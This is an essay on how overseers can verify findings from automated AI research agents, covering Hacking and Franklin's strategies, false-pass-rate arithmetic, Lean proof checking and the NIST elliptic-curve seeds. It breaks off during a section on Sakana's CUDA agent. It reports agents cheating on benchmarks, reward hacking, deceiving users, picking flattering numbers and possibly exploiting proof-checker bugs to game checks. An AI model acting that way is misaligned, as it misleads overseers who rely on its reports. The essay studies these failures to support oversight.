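# How overseers can check the findings of automated research agents

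## How scientists come to trust an experiment

The epistemology of experiment is the branch of philosophy of science that studies how scientists come to have good reason to believe an experimental result. Its classic cases come mostly from physics and laboratory biology, where people designed the experiments, ran them and wrote up the results. AI systems now do much of that work on their own, and readers of their papers have to decide whether to believe them. The strategies scientists already use to check results from microscopes and particle detectors are the obvious place to start.

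The modern discussion began in 1981, when the philosopher Ian Hacking asked whether we see through a microscope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) explains that Hacking was asking how we come to believe a result that depends on complicated equipment, and how we tell a valid result from an artifact. An artifact is a result that comes from the apparatus, the code or the procedure rather than from the thing under study.

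For a long time microscopists had no good way to tell whether what they saw was real. Xavier Bichat, whom many regard as the founder of histology (the study of living tissues), would not allow a microscope in his laboratory in 1800. Hacking, in *Microscopes*, a chapter of the 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, thinks Bichat was right, because the instruments of the day mostly showed their own optical faults. As late as the 1860s, people seriously debated whether the globules they saw through the lens, which were in fact artifacts, belonged to living matter.

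One of Hacking's two answers is that scientists intervene on the specimen as well as look at it. For example, a biologist watching through a microscope pushes a tiny glass needle through a cell wall and turns a screw to release fluid into one part of the cell. If the image changes as the biologist expected, that is a reason to believe both that the microscope works and that the cell part is where it appears to be.

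Scientists also trust a result when different instruments agree on it. Low-powered electron microscopes show small dots in red blood platelets, which biologists call dense bodies. These might be real, or they might be artifacts of the electron microscope. To find out, biologists fixed slices of platelet on a metal grid with a letter in each square, photographed them with the electron microscope, and looked at the same squares with a fluorescence microscope, which works by an unrelated physical process. The dots were in the same places. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, had expected to prove that dense bodies were artifacts, but after about five minutes with the finished pictures he saw that he was wrong. Hacking writes that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if two physical processes with almost nothing in common kept producing the same false pattern.

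The argument did not require anyone to know what dense bodies were, but it does depend heavily on the two processes being different. Two electron microscopes of the same make would also have agreed, but their agreement would have been much weaker evidence. Hacking also admits that the argument is not conclusive. People who see a dark patch in the same spot on a hot road from several angles conclude that it is a puddle and not a mirage, and they are occasionally wrong.

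### Franklin's seven strategies

Sometimes there is only one kind of instrument for the job, and sometimes nobody can intervene. An astronomer with a radio telescope cannot inject anything into a galaxy. Allan Franklin, a philosopher and historian of physics, therefore added further strategies to Hacking's two. The encyclopedia entry lists seven, each with a case from the history of science:

1. Calibration, in which the apparatus reproduces something already known. Physicists with a new type of spectrometer, an instrument that separates light by wavelength, can check that it shows the Balmer series, a familiar set of lines in the spectrum of hydrogen.
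2. Reproducing artifacts that ought to be there. Experimenters who measured the infrared spectra of organic molecules sometimes had to put the sample in an oil paste. The spectrum of the oil should then appear on top of the sample's, and seeing it there gives confidence in the rest of the measurement.
3. Eliminating plausible sources of error and alternative explanations, which Franklin calls the Sherlock Holmes strategy. Scientists who reported electric discharges in the rings of Saturn argued that faulty telemetry, lightning, dust and interactions with the planet's environment could not have caused the signal.
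4. Using the results themselves as an argument. Galileo's primitive telescope might have produced spurious spots of light near Jupiter, but hardly spots that went through eclipses and obeyed Kepler's third law of planetary motion.
5. Explaining the results with an independently well-supported theory of the phenomenon. Two experiments that found the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force, put its mass at about 81 and 80 GeV/c², and theory had predicted about 82.
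6. Using an apparatus that rests on a well-supported theory, as the electron microscope and the radio telescope do.
7. Statistical arguments. In the 1960s particle physicists looked for new particles as bumps above a smooth background, and accepted a bump that chance would produce in a given bin 0.27% of the time. They tightened the limit to 0.0064% once someone pointed out how many graphs the field plotted each year.

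Scientists rarely use one of these alone. The Saturn result, for instance, came from both Voyager 1 and Voyager 2, so it had some independent confirmation as well as the eliminations. Independent confirmation means getting the same result in a way that does not share the likely errors of the first.

Franklin's strategies give good reasons to believe a result, but according to the entry, no single strategy or fixed combination guarantees that the result is correct. Physicists have applied them conscientiously and still published results that turned out to be false. The list is also incomplete, and Franklin did not offer it as a set of rules. The sociologist Harry Collins saw an "experimenters' regress" in calibration, since scientists judge the apparatus by its results and the results by the apparatus. Franklin replies that a community can make a reasoned judgment without a formal rule for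 it. That seems right, though it depends heavily on the people doing the judging.

### From experiments to simulations

The strategies had already been extended from physical apparatus to software before anyone needed them for AI. A computer simulation is a program that calculates, step by step, the approximate behavior of a mathematical model, such as a model of the climate. Wendy Parker (2008), in *Franklin, Holmes, and the Epistemology of Computer Simulation*, argued that Franklin's strategies have direct counterparts in simulation. Running the program on a problem with a known solution corresponds to pointing a spectrometer at hydrogen, and solving the same equations by a different numerical technique corresponds to switching microscopes. Rerunning the program with smaller time steps is a weaker test than changing the technique, because the two runs are more likely to go wrong in the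 same way.

Parker also ranked the strategies, which Franklin had not done. She argued that the Sherlock Holmes strategy deserves a privileged place because a scientist can succeed with several of the others and still lack a justified belief in the result, while a slightly elaborated version of the Holmes strategy is enough by itself. For example, a spectrometer can reproduce the Balmer series perfectly and still give wrong readings at the wavelengths the physicist cares about. A physicist who has ruled out each of the ways this kind of study can go wrong has better grounds for believing the result.

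This method requires a list of possible errors to check. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*, Parker complained in a companion paper that much evaluation of simulations did little more than compare the output with some observations, with little argument about what the match showed. She wanted an account of the "canonical errors" of simulation and ways to probe for each. Established sciences have built such lists over decades by learning from their mistakes. The list for research by AI systems is only a few years old and still growing.

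Parker points out in a footnote that if modelers adjust a climate model's settings to match past rainfall records, the match should add little or nothing to confidence in its forecasts, because it would have happened whether or not the model was any good. She extends the point to every strategy on Franklin's list, arguing that a successful check has no value if ad hoc fiddling guaranteed the success. She was thinking of scientists with a parameter to tune, but a system that can run thousands of adjustments overnight has far more room to fiddle.

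### What changes with automated research agents

An automated research agent is an AI system that plans studies, runs them and reports findings with little human help. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the term somewhat more widely, to include any system built on a language model that carries out at least one stage of research and itself selects the next action within that stage. The overseer is the person, team or institution that must decide whether to accept the agent's finding, such as a journal editor, a manager with a budget, or a safety team deciding whether to rely on a new method.

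An agent may shape the experiment, the evidence that comes out of it, and the account of both. A spectrometer can be badly built or badly aligned, but it does not select the best spectrum from forty runs or write the paragraph explaining why that spectrum is trustworthy. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, similarly argues that existing ways of verifying experiments do not account for agents that make thousands of decisions without human involvement.

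Human experimenters also make choices that sometimes mislead them. Einstein and de Haas, measuring a magnetic property of the electron, stopped looking for systematic errors when their value agreed with their theoretical model. Later repetitions settled on a different value. One of the experiments searching for weak neutral currents, a type of particle interaction, was originally designed with a trigger that would have prevented the physicists from ever observing one. Experimenters have long influenced their results in such ways, so a skeptic could fairly ask what is new about the problem when the experimenter is an automated agent.

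What is new, mostly, is that one system now fills roles that used to be separate. Franklin's strategies assume a person who stands apart from the instrument and puts it to the test. When an agent writes that it calibrated its method on known cases, that sentence is one more claim by the agent. The overseer has to repeat the calibration, or else find a record of it that the agent could not have shaped. Such records are often missing. Among the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues coded, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces that someone would need to reproduce a run. (A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, and a trace or execution log is the record of the commands an agent ran and the outputs it received.)

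The volume of agents' output makes this worse. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) contrasts software, where code is quick to write and strong tests check it at every step, with empirical science, where claims must be tested against nature through controls, perturbations and independent replications. Agents that speed up the analysis without changing the experiments can produce plausible positive results in bulk. The contrast somewhat overstates how reliable software tests are, since agents have learned to fool those too, but the worry about empirical fields seems sound. Writing a convincing paper used to take months, and the effort filtered out some bad ones, but that filter is mostly gone.

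### Honest error, reward hacking and deception

An agent's false finding can come about in at least three ways, and the differences affect which check is likely to catch it.

An agent can make honest errors, such as misreading a column, trusting a broken script, or drawing a conclusion its data do not support. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (April 2026) provides evidence that such errors are common. It examined the recorded reasoning of agents based on language models. On problems that required testing hypotheses, the agents ignored evidence in 68% of the recorded runs and revised a belief in response to a refutation in only 26%. Changing the software around the model did not remove the pattern. Newer models may do better, but an agent that reasons this way will produce false findings even without a motive.

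Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure was meant to track. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives some of the older examples. A simulated boat circled endlessly to collect bonus points instead of finishing the race. A digital claw hovered in front of a ball, making the human watching think it had a grip. A network meant to detect pneumonia in chest scans learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had more pneumonia, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The pneumonia case is also an ordinary scientific artifact, which can be explained without supposing that the network intended to deceive anyone.

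Current agents often cheat knowingly. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents hard tasks in ten categories, each with an opportunity to cheat and a context that made clear that honest work was expected. Averaged over the categories, the agents' cheating rates ranged from 11% to 78%. In mathematical research, where the agents had to prove an open conjecture independently but could open an archive containing a claimed proof, every agent cheated at least 52% of the time. In a protein-design task, after seven of its designs were rejected, Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in its next action.

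These rates come from tests that deliberately gave agents opportunities to cheat, so they don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary research. They also include cheating that doesn't produce a false finding. An agent that copies a proof from an archive misrepresents its own ability, but the proof may be correct. For an overseer who wants to know whether a finding is true, reward hacking is harmful when it gets a false claim accepted.

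An agent may go further and deliberately deceive the overseer, acting so that the overseer will believe something false about the finding or how the agent reached it. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the evaluation group METR catalogues cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and scores overreach and deception separately. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved elements of both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None involved an agent effectively disabling a monitor or erasing the evidence from its logs. This is somewhat reassuring, but METR relies mostly on public reports and says it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

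In practice, it is often hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a benchmark in which nine agents had each attempted fifteen open research problems. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers for integrity, although its criteria for overt cheating, such as hard-coded values, had almost never been triggered. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. They found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Such a number could be a bookkeeping mistake or the most flattering one available, and it is impossible to tell which from the number alone.

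It would be a mistake to assume that every agent manipulates its results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two agent-written papers whose reviewers read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had committed. Seven of eleven people had expected the agent to cherry-pick or otherwise massage its results, but the reviewers found no sign of this. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favor of negative results. Two papers are too few to show that this is typical, and some collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was itself a bit like reward hacking.

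An honest mistake has no tendency to look good, so a competent check has a fair chance of catching it. Reward hacking tends to exploit whatever the check doesn't cover. A deceptive agent may also tamper with the records that the overseer would use to investigate. We can say an agent is "gaming a check" whenever it passes by means that don't depend on the claim being true, whether or not it intends to deceive. Parker's tuned rainfall model is a mild example.

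### How much a passed check is worth

Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, found that the various strategies rest on the same argument, that a hypothesis gains support by passing a severe test. In her terms, a test is severe if the hypothesis would very probably fail it if the hypothesis were false. Hacking's dense bodies are a good example. If the dots had been artifacts, two unrelated microscopes would almost certainly have shown them in different places, so the matching positions are evidence that the dots were real.

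Two probabilities describe a check of this kind. The true-pass rate is the probability that a true claim passes it, and the false-pass rate is the probability that a false claim passes. Mayo's severe test is one with a low false-pass rate. Together with the odds that the claim was true to begin with, the two rates determine how far a pass should move an overseer:

posterior odds = prior odds × (true-pass rate ÷ false-pass rate)

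This is the odds form of Bayes' theorem. The probability that a claim is true and passes is the prior probability that it is true times the true-pass rate. The probability that it is false and passes is the prior probability that it is false times the false-pass rate. Dividing the first by the second gives the formula. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, recommended the same form for judging medical studies, using the usual name for the ratio of the two rates, the likelihood ratio.

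If a claim has a 20% chance of being true before anyone checks it, its prior odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose the check passes 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. The ratio of these rates is 9, so a pass raises the odds to 2.25 and the probability that the claim is true to 2.25 ÷ 3.25, or 69%. If agents learn to game the check so that 60% of false claims pass, the ratio falls to 1.5, the posterior odds to 0.375, and the probability to 27%, but the overseer still sees only that the claim passed.

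Counting claims makes it easier to see why. Of 100 such claims, 20 are true and 80 are false:

| False-pass rate | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Chance that a passed claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| 10% | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| 60% | 18 | 48 | 27% |
| 90% | 18 | 72 | 20% |

In the last row, the check passes false claims as readily as true ones, so the probability stays at the initial 20%. The rainfall model had the same problem, because its match was bound to happen. The table also suggests that reducing false passes helps more than increasing true passes. Halving the false-pass rate from 10% to 5% raises the final probability from 69% to 82%, while a perfect true-pass rate would raise it only to 71% if the false-pass rate stayed at 10%. A second check of the same quality would raise the 69% to about 95%, but only if its errors were independent of the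 first one's, which is another form of Hacking's condition about unrelated physical processes.

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applies equivalent arithmetic to human science and adds a term for bias, the share of would-be negative analyses that researchers report as findings anyway. Pauker gives the likelihood ratio with this term included. For a typical study, which detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports a nonexistent one 5% of the time, the ratio is 16 without bias. If bias turns 10% of the would-be negative analyses into findings, the ratio drops to about 5.7, and at 30% it is about 2.6. An agent that tries many analyses and reports the favorable one lowers the ratio in the same way.

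The prior probability of a finding can matter even more than the check. Ioannidis imagines a study of 100,000 gene variants, of which perhaps ten are linked to schizophrenia, so the prior odds for any one variant are about 1 in 10,000. A statistically significant result in a study with 60% power multiplies those odds by twelve, but the variant is still almost certainly not linked to the disease. Agents that generate thousands of hypotheses are in much the same position, unless they are very good at picking likely ones.

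Mayo rejects Bayesian probabilities as a general theory of scientific inference and criticizes Franklin for relying on them, partly because scientists seldom have a defensible prior for a new hypothesis. She thinks scientists need methods with a known capacity to detect error. Her objection is strong for a single bold conjecture but weaker for an overseer who receives a steady stream of claims from one agent and can at least estimate what share of the earlier ones held up. Mayo herself does not extend this criticism to personal decisions and statistical problems where priors are less troublesome. Under either approach, the overseer needs the false-pass rate, meaning how often a check passes a false claim.

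That rate is also the hardest of the three numbers to estimate, because it depends on who is making the claims as well as on the check. A statistical test or a panel of reviewers may stop nine in ten of the false claims that careful people make by accident, but far fewer of those from a system that has had a thousand attempts to learn what passes. An overseer who measures a check only on honest mistakes will get the 10% in the example, when the actual rate may be the 60%.

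## OpenAI's proofs and the elliptic-curve seeds: claims a computer can check

Overseers can get the false-pass rate lowest in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof step by step no matter who wrote it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

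Refereeing one difficult paper can take months, so nobody was going to read all 722 of OpenAI's manuscripts soon. About 45% of them came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. OpenAI cautioned that some results without such code might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). The first errors turned up within a day, and on October 7 OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error that broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*).

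None of the three papers had Lean code. This is weak evidence that Lean would have caught the mistake, since more than half of the papers had no code and the three shared a single error. The way Lean works is a better reason to expect it to catch sign errors.

### What Lean checks

A formal proof is one that someone has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does this, because there are too many steps for a person, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. With Lean, it goes roughly like this:

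1. The author, who may be a person or an AI system, writes the theorem's statement as code. Every term in it needs a definition, either from Lean's main library, mathlib, or from the author.
2. The author writes a proof, usually as a series of instructions for building one.
3. Lean's front end expands the instructions into a fully explicit proof, with nothing left to the reader's intuition.
4. A program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier checked results. If a single step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

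An invalid step that depends on a wrong sign would fail at the fourth stage. The kernel's check does not rely on the author or the front end being trustworthy, so it works equally well on a proof from a careful mathematician and one from an agent that would cheat.

Formal proofs used to be rare because people had to write them by hand. For example, Hales says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, AI systems began writing formal proofs on a large scale. In September, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI agents wrote in 11 days.

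Nobody is going to read a proof of 13 million lines, but a reader can still ask whether the statement at the top is right and whether the check was fair. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, proposes four questions about AI-generated code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarizes them as whether the code states what the text claims, whether it compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof.

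### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A computer can't settle the first question. Xena illustrates this with a two-line attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The code looks right and compiles, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this particular mistake, because nobody could prove the statement.

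It is worse when a slip makes the statement easier. Goldbach's conjecture, which is still open, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone might write most of it in Lean like this:

*For every even number n ≥ 6, there are primes p and q such that p + q − n = 0.*

In ordinary arithmetic, p + q − n = 0 means the same as p + q = n. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0, not −14. That means p = 3 and q = 3 satisfy the first equation whenever n is at least 6. The proof takes a couple of lines, because it only has to show that 3 is prime and that 6 − n = 0. Every step is valid and Lean accepts the proof, but it has nothing to do with Goldbach's conjecture.

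*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) deliberately constructs a misleading statement of this kind. Six kernels accepted its proof, which added no axioms and left no gaps. The pair (3, 3) satisfied the formula for all 999,998 even numbers tested, but its sum was correct only for 6. Running more kernels would not have helped, because they would all have checked the same wrong statement. Trying the formula on a single number, such as 20, exposes the problem.

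That kind of spot check is easy when the statement is one line long, but much harder when it depends on definitions that mathlib does not yet contain. According to Xena, a recent attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture in Lean relies on over 10,000 lines beyond mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions needed to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

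The author thinks the strongest evidence for the statement, by far, is that Axiom's system proved it. If someone had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the list would probably be incomplete, so the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. This argument works well for accidental errors but is weaker when a system can edit the definitions until a proof goes through, because the system would stop at the first version it could prove, whether or not that version was right.

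Sometimes the mismatch is much cruder, and the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. Xena found this in about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, or one in eight. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees a paper with a folder of Lean code next to it could easily assume that the code certifies the paper.

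A newer OpenAI release has a similar gap. In December 2026 the company posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, roughly the claim that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many such exotic spheres, which needs a separate check.

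People also overstate what they have proved in Lean. When the owners of Artificial Wasteland applied the four questions to the 26 Lean files behind their website, six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. All thirteen were in the prose, which kernels don't check. This was a single small site audited by its owners, so the proportion may not mean much.

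A Lean proof may also fail to support the paper's written argument, even if the theorem is right. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the proof's meaning to get something that compiles. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and that the formal proof does not correspond to the written one. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve.

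An overseer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can ignore the written proof, provided that the formal statement is right. But a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper needs the written proof to be right too. The failure of two other manuscripts along with the first one in October shows why. The impossibility result is about all possible texts, so it does not stop an expert from reading a particular statement and seeing that it is correct.

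### Axioms, gaps and bugs

Every proof starts from axioms, statements that mathematicians accept without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice, but an author can declare more. In the extreme case, an agent could declare the theorem itself as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, and Lean would accept the proof.

Lean also has a keyword, *sorry*, that marks a gap for the author to fill in later. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post on an earlier OpenAI release, explains that if one lemma contains a *sorry*, Lean still accepts every result that depends on it. Some commands rely on Lean's compiler for part of the checking, so the reader has to trust much more code. The ten main files in that earlier release had no gaps, no extra axioms and no such commands.

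These tricks are easy to find, because Lean will print the axioms behind any theorem on request. But the list needs some interpretation. When Artificial Wasteland's owners moved to a newer version of Lean, eight of their theorems began to list the axiom of choice, although the theorems' meaning had not changed. The new version used a different proof of a minor fact in its own library.

Someone who didn't produce the result also has to run the check, which can be difficult. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He or she first put the code in a sandbox, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files, and then ran out of memory. Xena's author declined to make claims about the proof until Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

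Even a complete proof with no extra axioms can be wrong if Lean's kernel has a bug, and in July 2026 it had one. Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. (The conjecture is that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, you always end up at 1.) The proof exploited a missing check in the kernel, so Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which anything follows. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after the report.

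A second kernel should have caught the false proof, but the proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote separately in another programming language. That version had an unrelated bug, which someone had reported and fixed the week before, and the proof relied on both this bug and the one in the first kernel. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda bug report. If it had, this would be a very clear case of gaming a check.

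It is still worth running a second kernel. The false proof needed a different bug in each of two separate programs, and de Moura advises keeping both up to date. When OpenAI helped look for more bugs in the official kernel, using an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, it found several, and nanoda caught all of them. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the original bug because that part of its design was copied from the official kernel. As with Hacking's point about microscopes, agreement between two kernels is worth much less if one is partly a copy of the other.

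The mathematician Benjamin Friedman raises a more basic objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes theorems that people have verified in Lean, but regards this trust as essentially an appeal to authority, since a person who has not studied a proof does not personally know that the theorem is true. That is fair, but the authority here is a program that anyone can run and that many people are trying to break, which makes it a better authority than the agent's own claim.

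### Why thousands of failures do no harm

OpenAI's model made no progress on more than 3,600 of the problems. In a field that relies on statistical tests, this would be worrying, because each extra attempt gives a false claim another chance to pass by luck. If a test passes 5% of false claims, about 200 of every 4,000 false claims tested would pass.

Proofs are different because no series of valid steps leads to a false statement, assuming the axioms are consistent. A correct kernel will therefore reject every attempt to prove one, however many the agent makes. The expected number of false claims that pass is the number of attempts times the false-pass rate, which is then zero. An overseer with a checked proof doesn't need to know how many other attempts the agent discarded, though the failures do matter for judging how good the model is at mathematics.

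The computer check only covers the step from the formal statement to its proof. A model that makes thousands of attempts is more likely to hit a kernel bug, or to find a wording of the theorem that is easier to prove than the original. A person has to judge whether the wording is faithful, and may get it wrong. It therefore helps if someone other than the agent writes the formal statement before the agent starts work on the proof.

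### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

Some claims outside pure mathematics are almost as easy to check. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* announced the answer to an old puzzle in cryptography. ECDSA is a widely used method for digital signatures, which prove that a message came from the holder of a secret key. It relies on elliptic curves, which are usually defined by equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST published a set of recommended curves.

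Each of these curves comes with a seed, a string of 160 bits. A standard procedure runs the seed through a hash function and uses the result to set the coefficient b. Nobody can predict the function's output without running it, so nobody can choose a convenient b directly. But someone who knew of a secret weakness in certain curves could try seeds until one produced a weak curve. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds and never explained where they came from.

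People had some reason to be suspicious, since the NSA had put a backdoor into another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook (2026) recalls in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. The best available explanation was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made the seeds by hashing a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and had then forgotten the exact words. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for finding them.

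An internal version of Anthropic's Claude found that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, and that there was no joke. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes writing a separate program to verify this. The program starts the generator from a clock reading in seconds, then draws 20 bytes (160 bits) as a candidate seed. If the resulting curve fails the standard's requirements, the program draws the next 20 bytes and tries again. One then compares the surviving seeds with the ones NIST published.

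They match. For the five curves over prime fields, which are the ones people mostly use, Valsorda's program gives:

| Curve | Clock reading (UTC) | Candidate that matched |
|---|---|---|
| P-192 | May 18, 1997, 14:45:34 | 139th |
| P-224 | April 3, 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026th |
| P-256 | August 16, 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842nd |
| P-384 | August 30, 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688th |
| P-521 | August 8, 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136th |

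Could this be a coincidence? With enough clock readings and enough generators to try, a search is bound to turn up something that looks like a pattern. But there are 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds. If the recipe were wrong and its output had nothing to do with the real seeds, each candidate would have a 1 in 2¹⁶⁰ chance of equaling a particular published seed. Suppose that Claude had searched through 2⁶⁰ candidates, about a billion billion. The chance of even one accidental match is then at most

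2⁶⁰ × 2⁻¹⁶⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

Allowing for a search of 2⁶⁰ candidates is generous. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so trying 10,000 candidates for each second would take about 2³⁹ attempts. Claude could have searched that thoroughly with more than a million different recipes and still have stayed under 2⁶⁰. Once the first match had fixed the recipe, every other seed was a new test of it, with a chance of about 2⁻¹²¹ of matching by accident.

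The whole seed needs to match. If someone compared only the first 32 bits, a search through 2⁶⁰ candidates would produce about 270 million (2²⁸) accidental matches, and an agent could pick the one with the most plausible explanation.

A program could also reproduce the seeds because someone had hidden them inside it, but that is easy to rule out here. The generator is a public standard, so the only free choices are the clock reading and the position in the sequence. For P-256, those two numbers take about 41 bits to write down, which is too few to hide the 160 correct bits that the program outputs.

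This is Franklin's strategy of using the results as an argument, as Galileo could with Jupiter's moons. Claude might have misread a file or lied about its methods, but neither would produce a short recipe that generates the published seeds. The argument is even stronger for the seeds than for Jupiter's moons, because it requires only counting and no theory of the phenomenon. The overseer doesn't need an execution log either, because the recipe would still be right if Claude had secretly found it in somebody's old notes, although that would change what we think of Claude's abilities.

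### From the match to the backdoor

The match shows how the NSA generated the seeds, but it doesn't rule out a hidden purpose in choosing them. Someone could have run the same recipe with many different clock readings, tested each curve for a secret weakness, and submitted a weak one. Seeds chosen that way would look just like the ones Valsorda reproduced.

The recipe limits how many seeds the NSA could have chosen from. Valsorda allows for any second in 1997 and 1998, and for any of the first 16 suitable candidates after it. That makes about a billion options, or 2³⁰, so someone could expect to hit a weak curve only if at least about one curve in a billion is weak. In 2017, the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a way to aim for a hypothetical class of weak curves. Their method needed 2⁷⁰ options. The recipe allows only about a trillionth as many, so Valsorda is right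 that the finding rules out their scenario.

Valsorda goes further and concludes that 2³⁰ options are too few for any backdoor that only the NSA could use. His conclusion holds only if weak curves are very rare. If a secret weakness affected one curve in a million, trying about a million clock readings would have been enough to find one. The main argument against that possibility predates Claude's discovery. In 2015, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that the NSA was unlikely to have known in the 1990s of a weakness that outside researchers still hadn't found. Outside researchers haven't found one in the decade since, which strengthens the argument.

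The recipe produces about twice as many acceptable seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped the others. Valsorda suspects something mundane, such as a bug, but found no explanation that fits well. For P-192, P-384 and P-521, the published seed was the first acceptable one after the clock reading. P-256 had one earlier acceptable seed, and P-224 had three. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, adds that the origins of one seed for another family of curves and of most of the base points are still unknown. Base points are the fixed points on the curves from which signature calculations start.

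Owen reports Anthropic's conclusion that a backdoor is now "much less plausible", which seems about right. Most practitioners were not seriously worried before, and the discovery removes most of the freedom that someone would have needed to plant a backdoor. But nobody can calculate the probability that there is no backdoor the way they can for an accidental match (2⁻¹⁰⁰), because it also depends on what the NSA knew about elliptic curves in 1997.

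## Sakana's CUDA Engineer: a faulty test mistaken for a speed-up

Anyone with the right computer can check a claim that one program is faster than another by running both and timing them. This can still be less reliable than checking a proof, because the timing test is also a program and may have faults that nobody has noticed. In February 2025, a faulty test led the Japanese startup Sakana AI to announce enormous speed-ups that were not real.

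Sakana built an agent, the AI CUDA Engineer, to write faster programs for graphics chips (GPUs), which do most of the computing in modern AI. Developers usually write AI models with PyTorch, a software library with ready-made GPU programs, called kernels, for common operations such as multiplying two matrices. (These are unrelated to the kernels that check Lean proofs.) A specialist can sometimes write a faster kernel in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, but few people have the skill.

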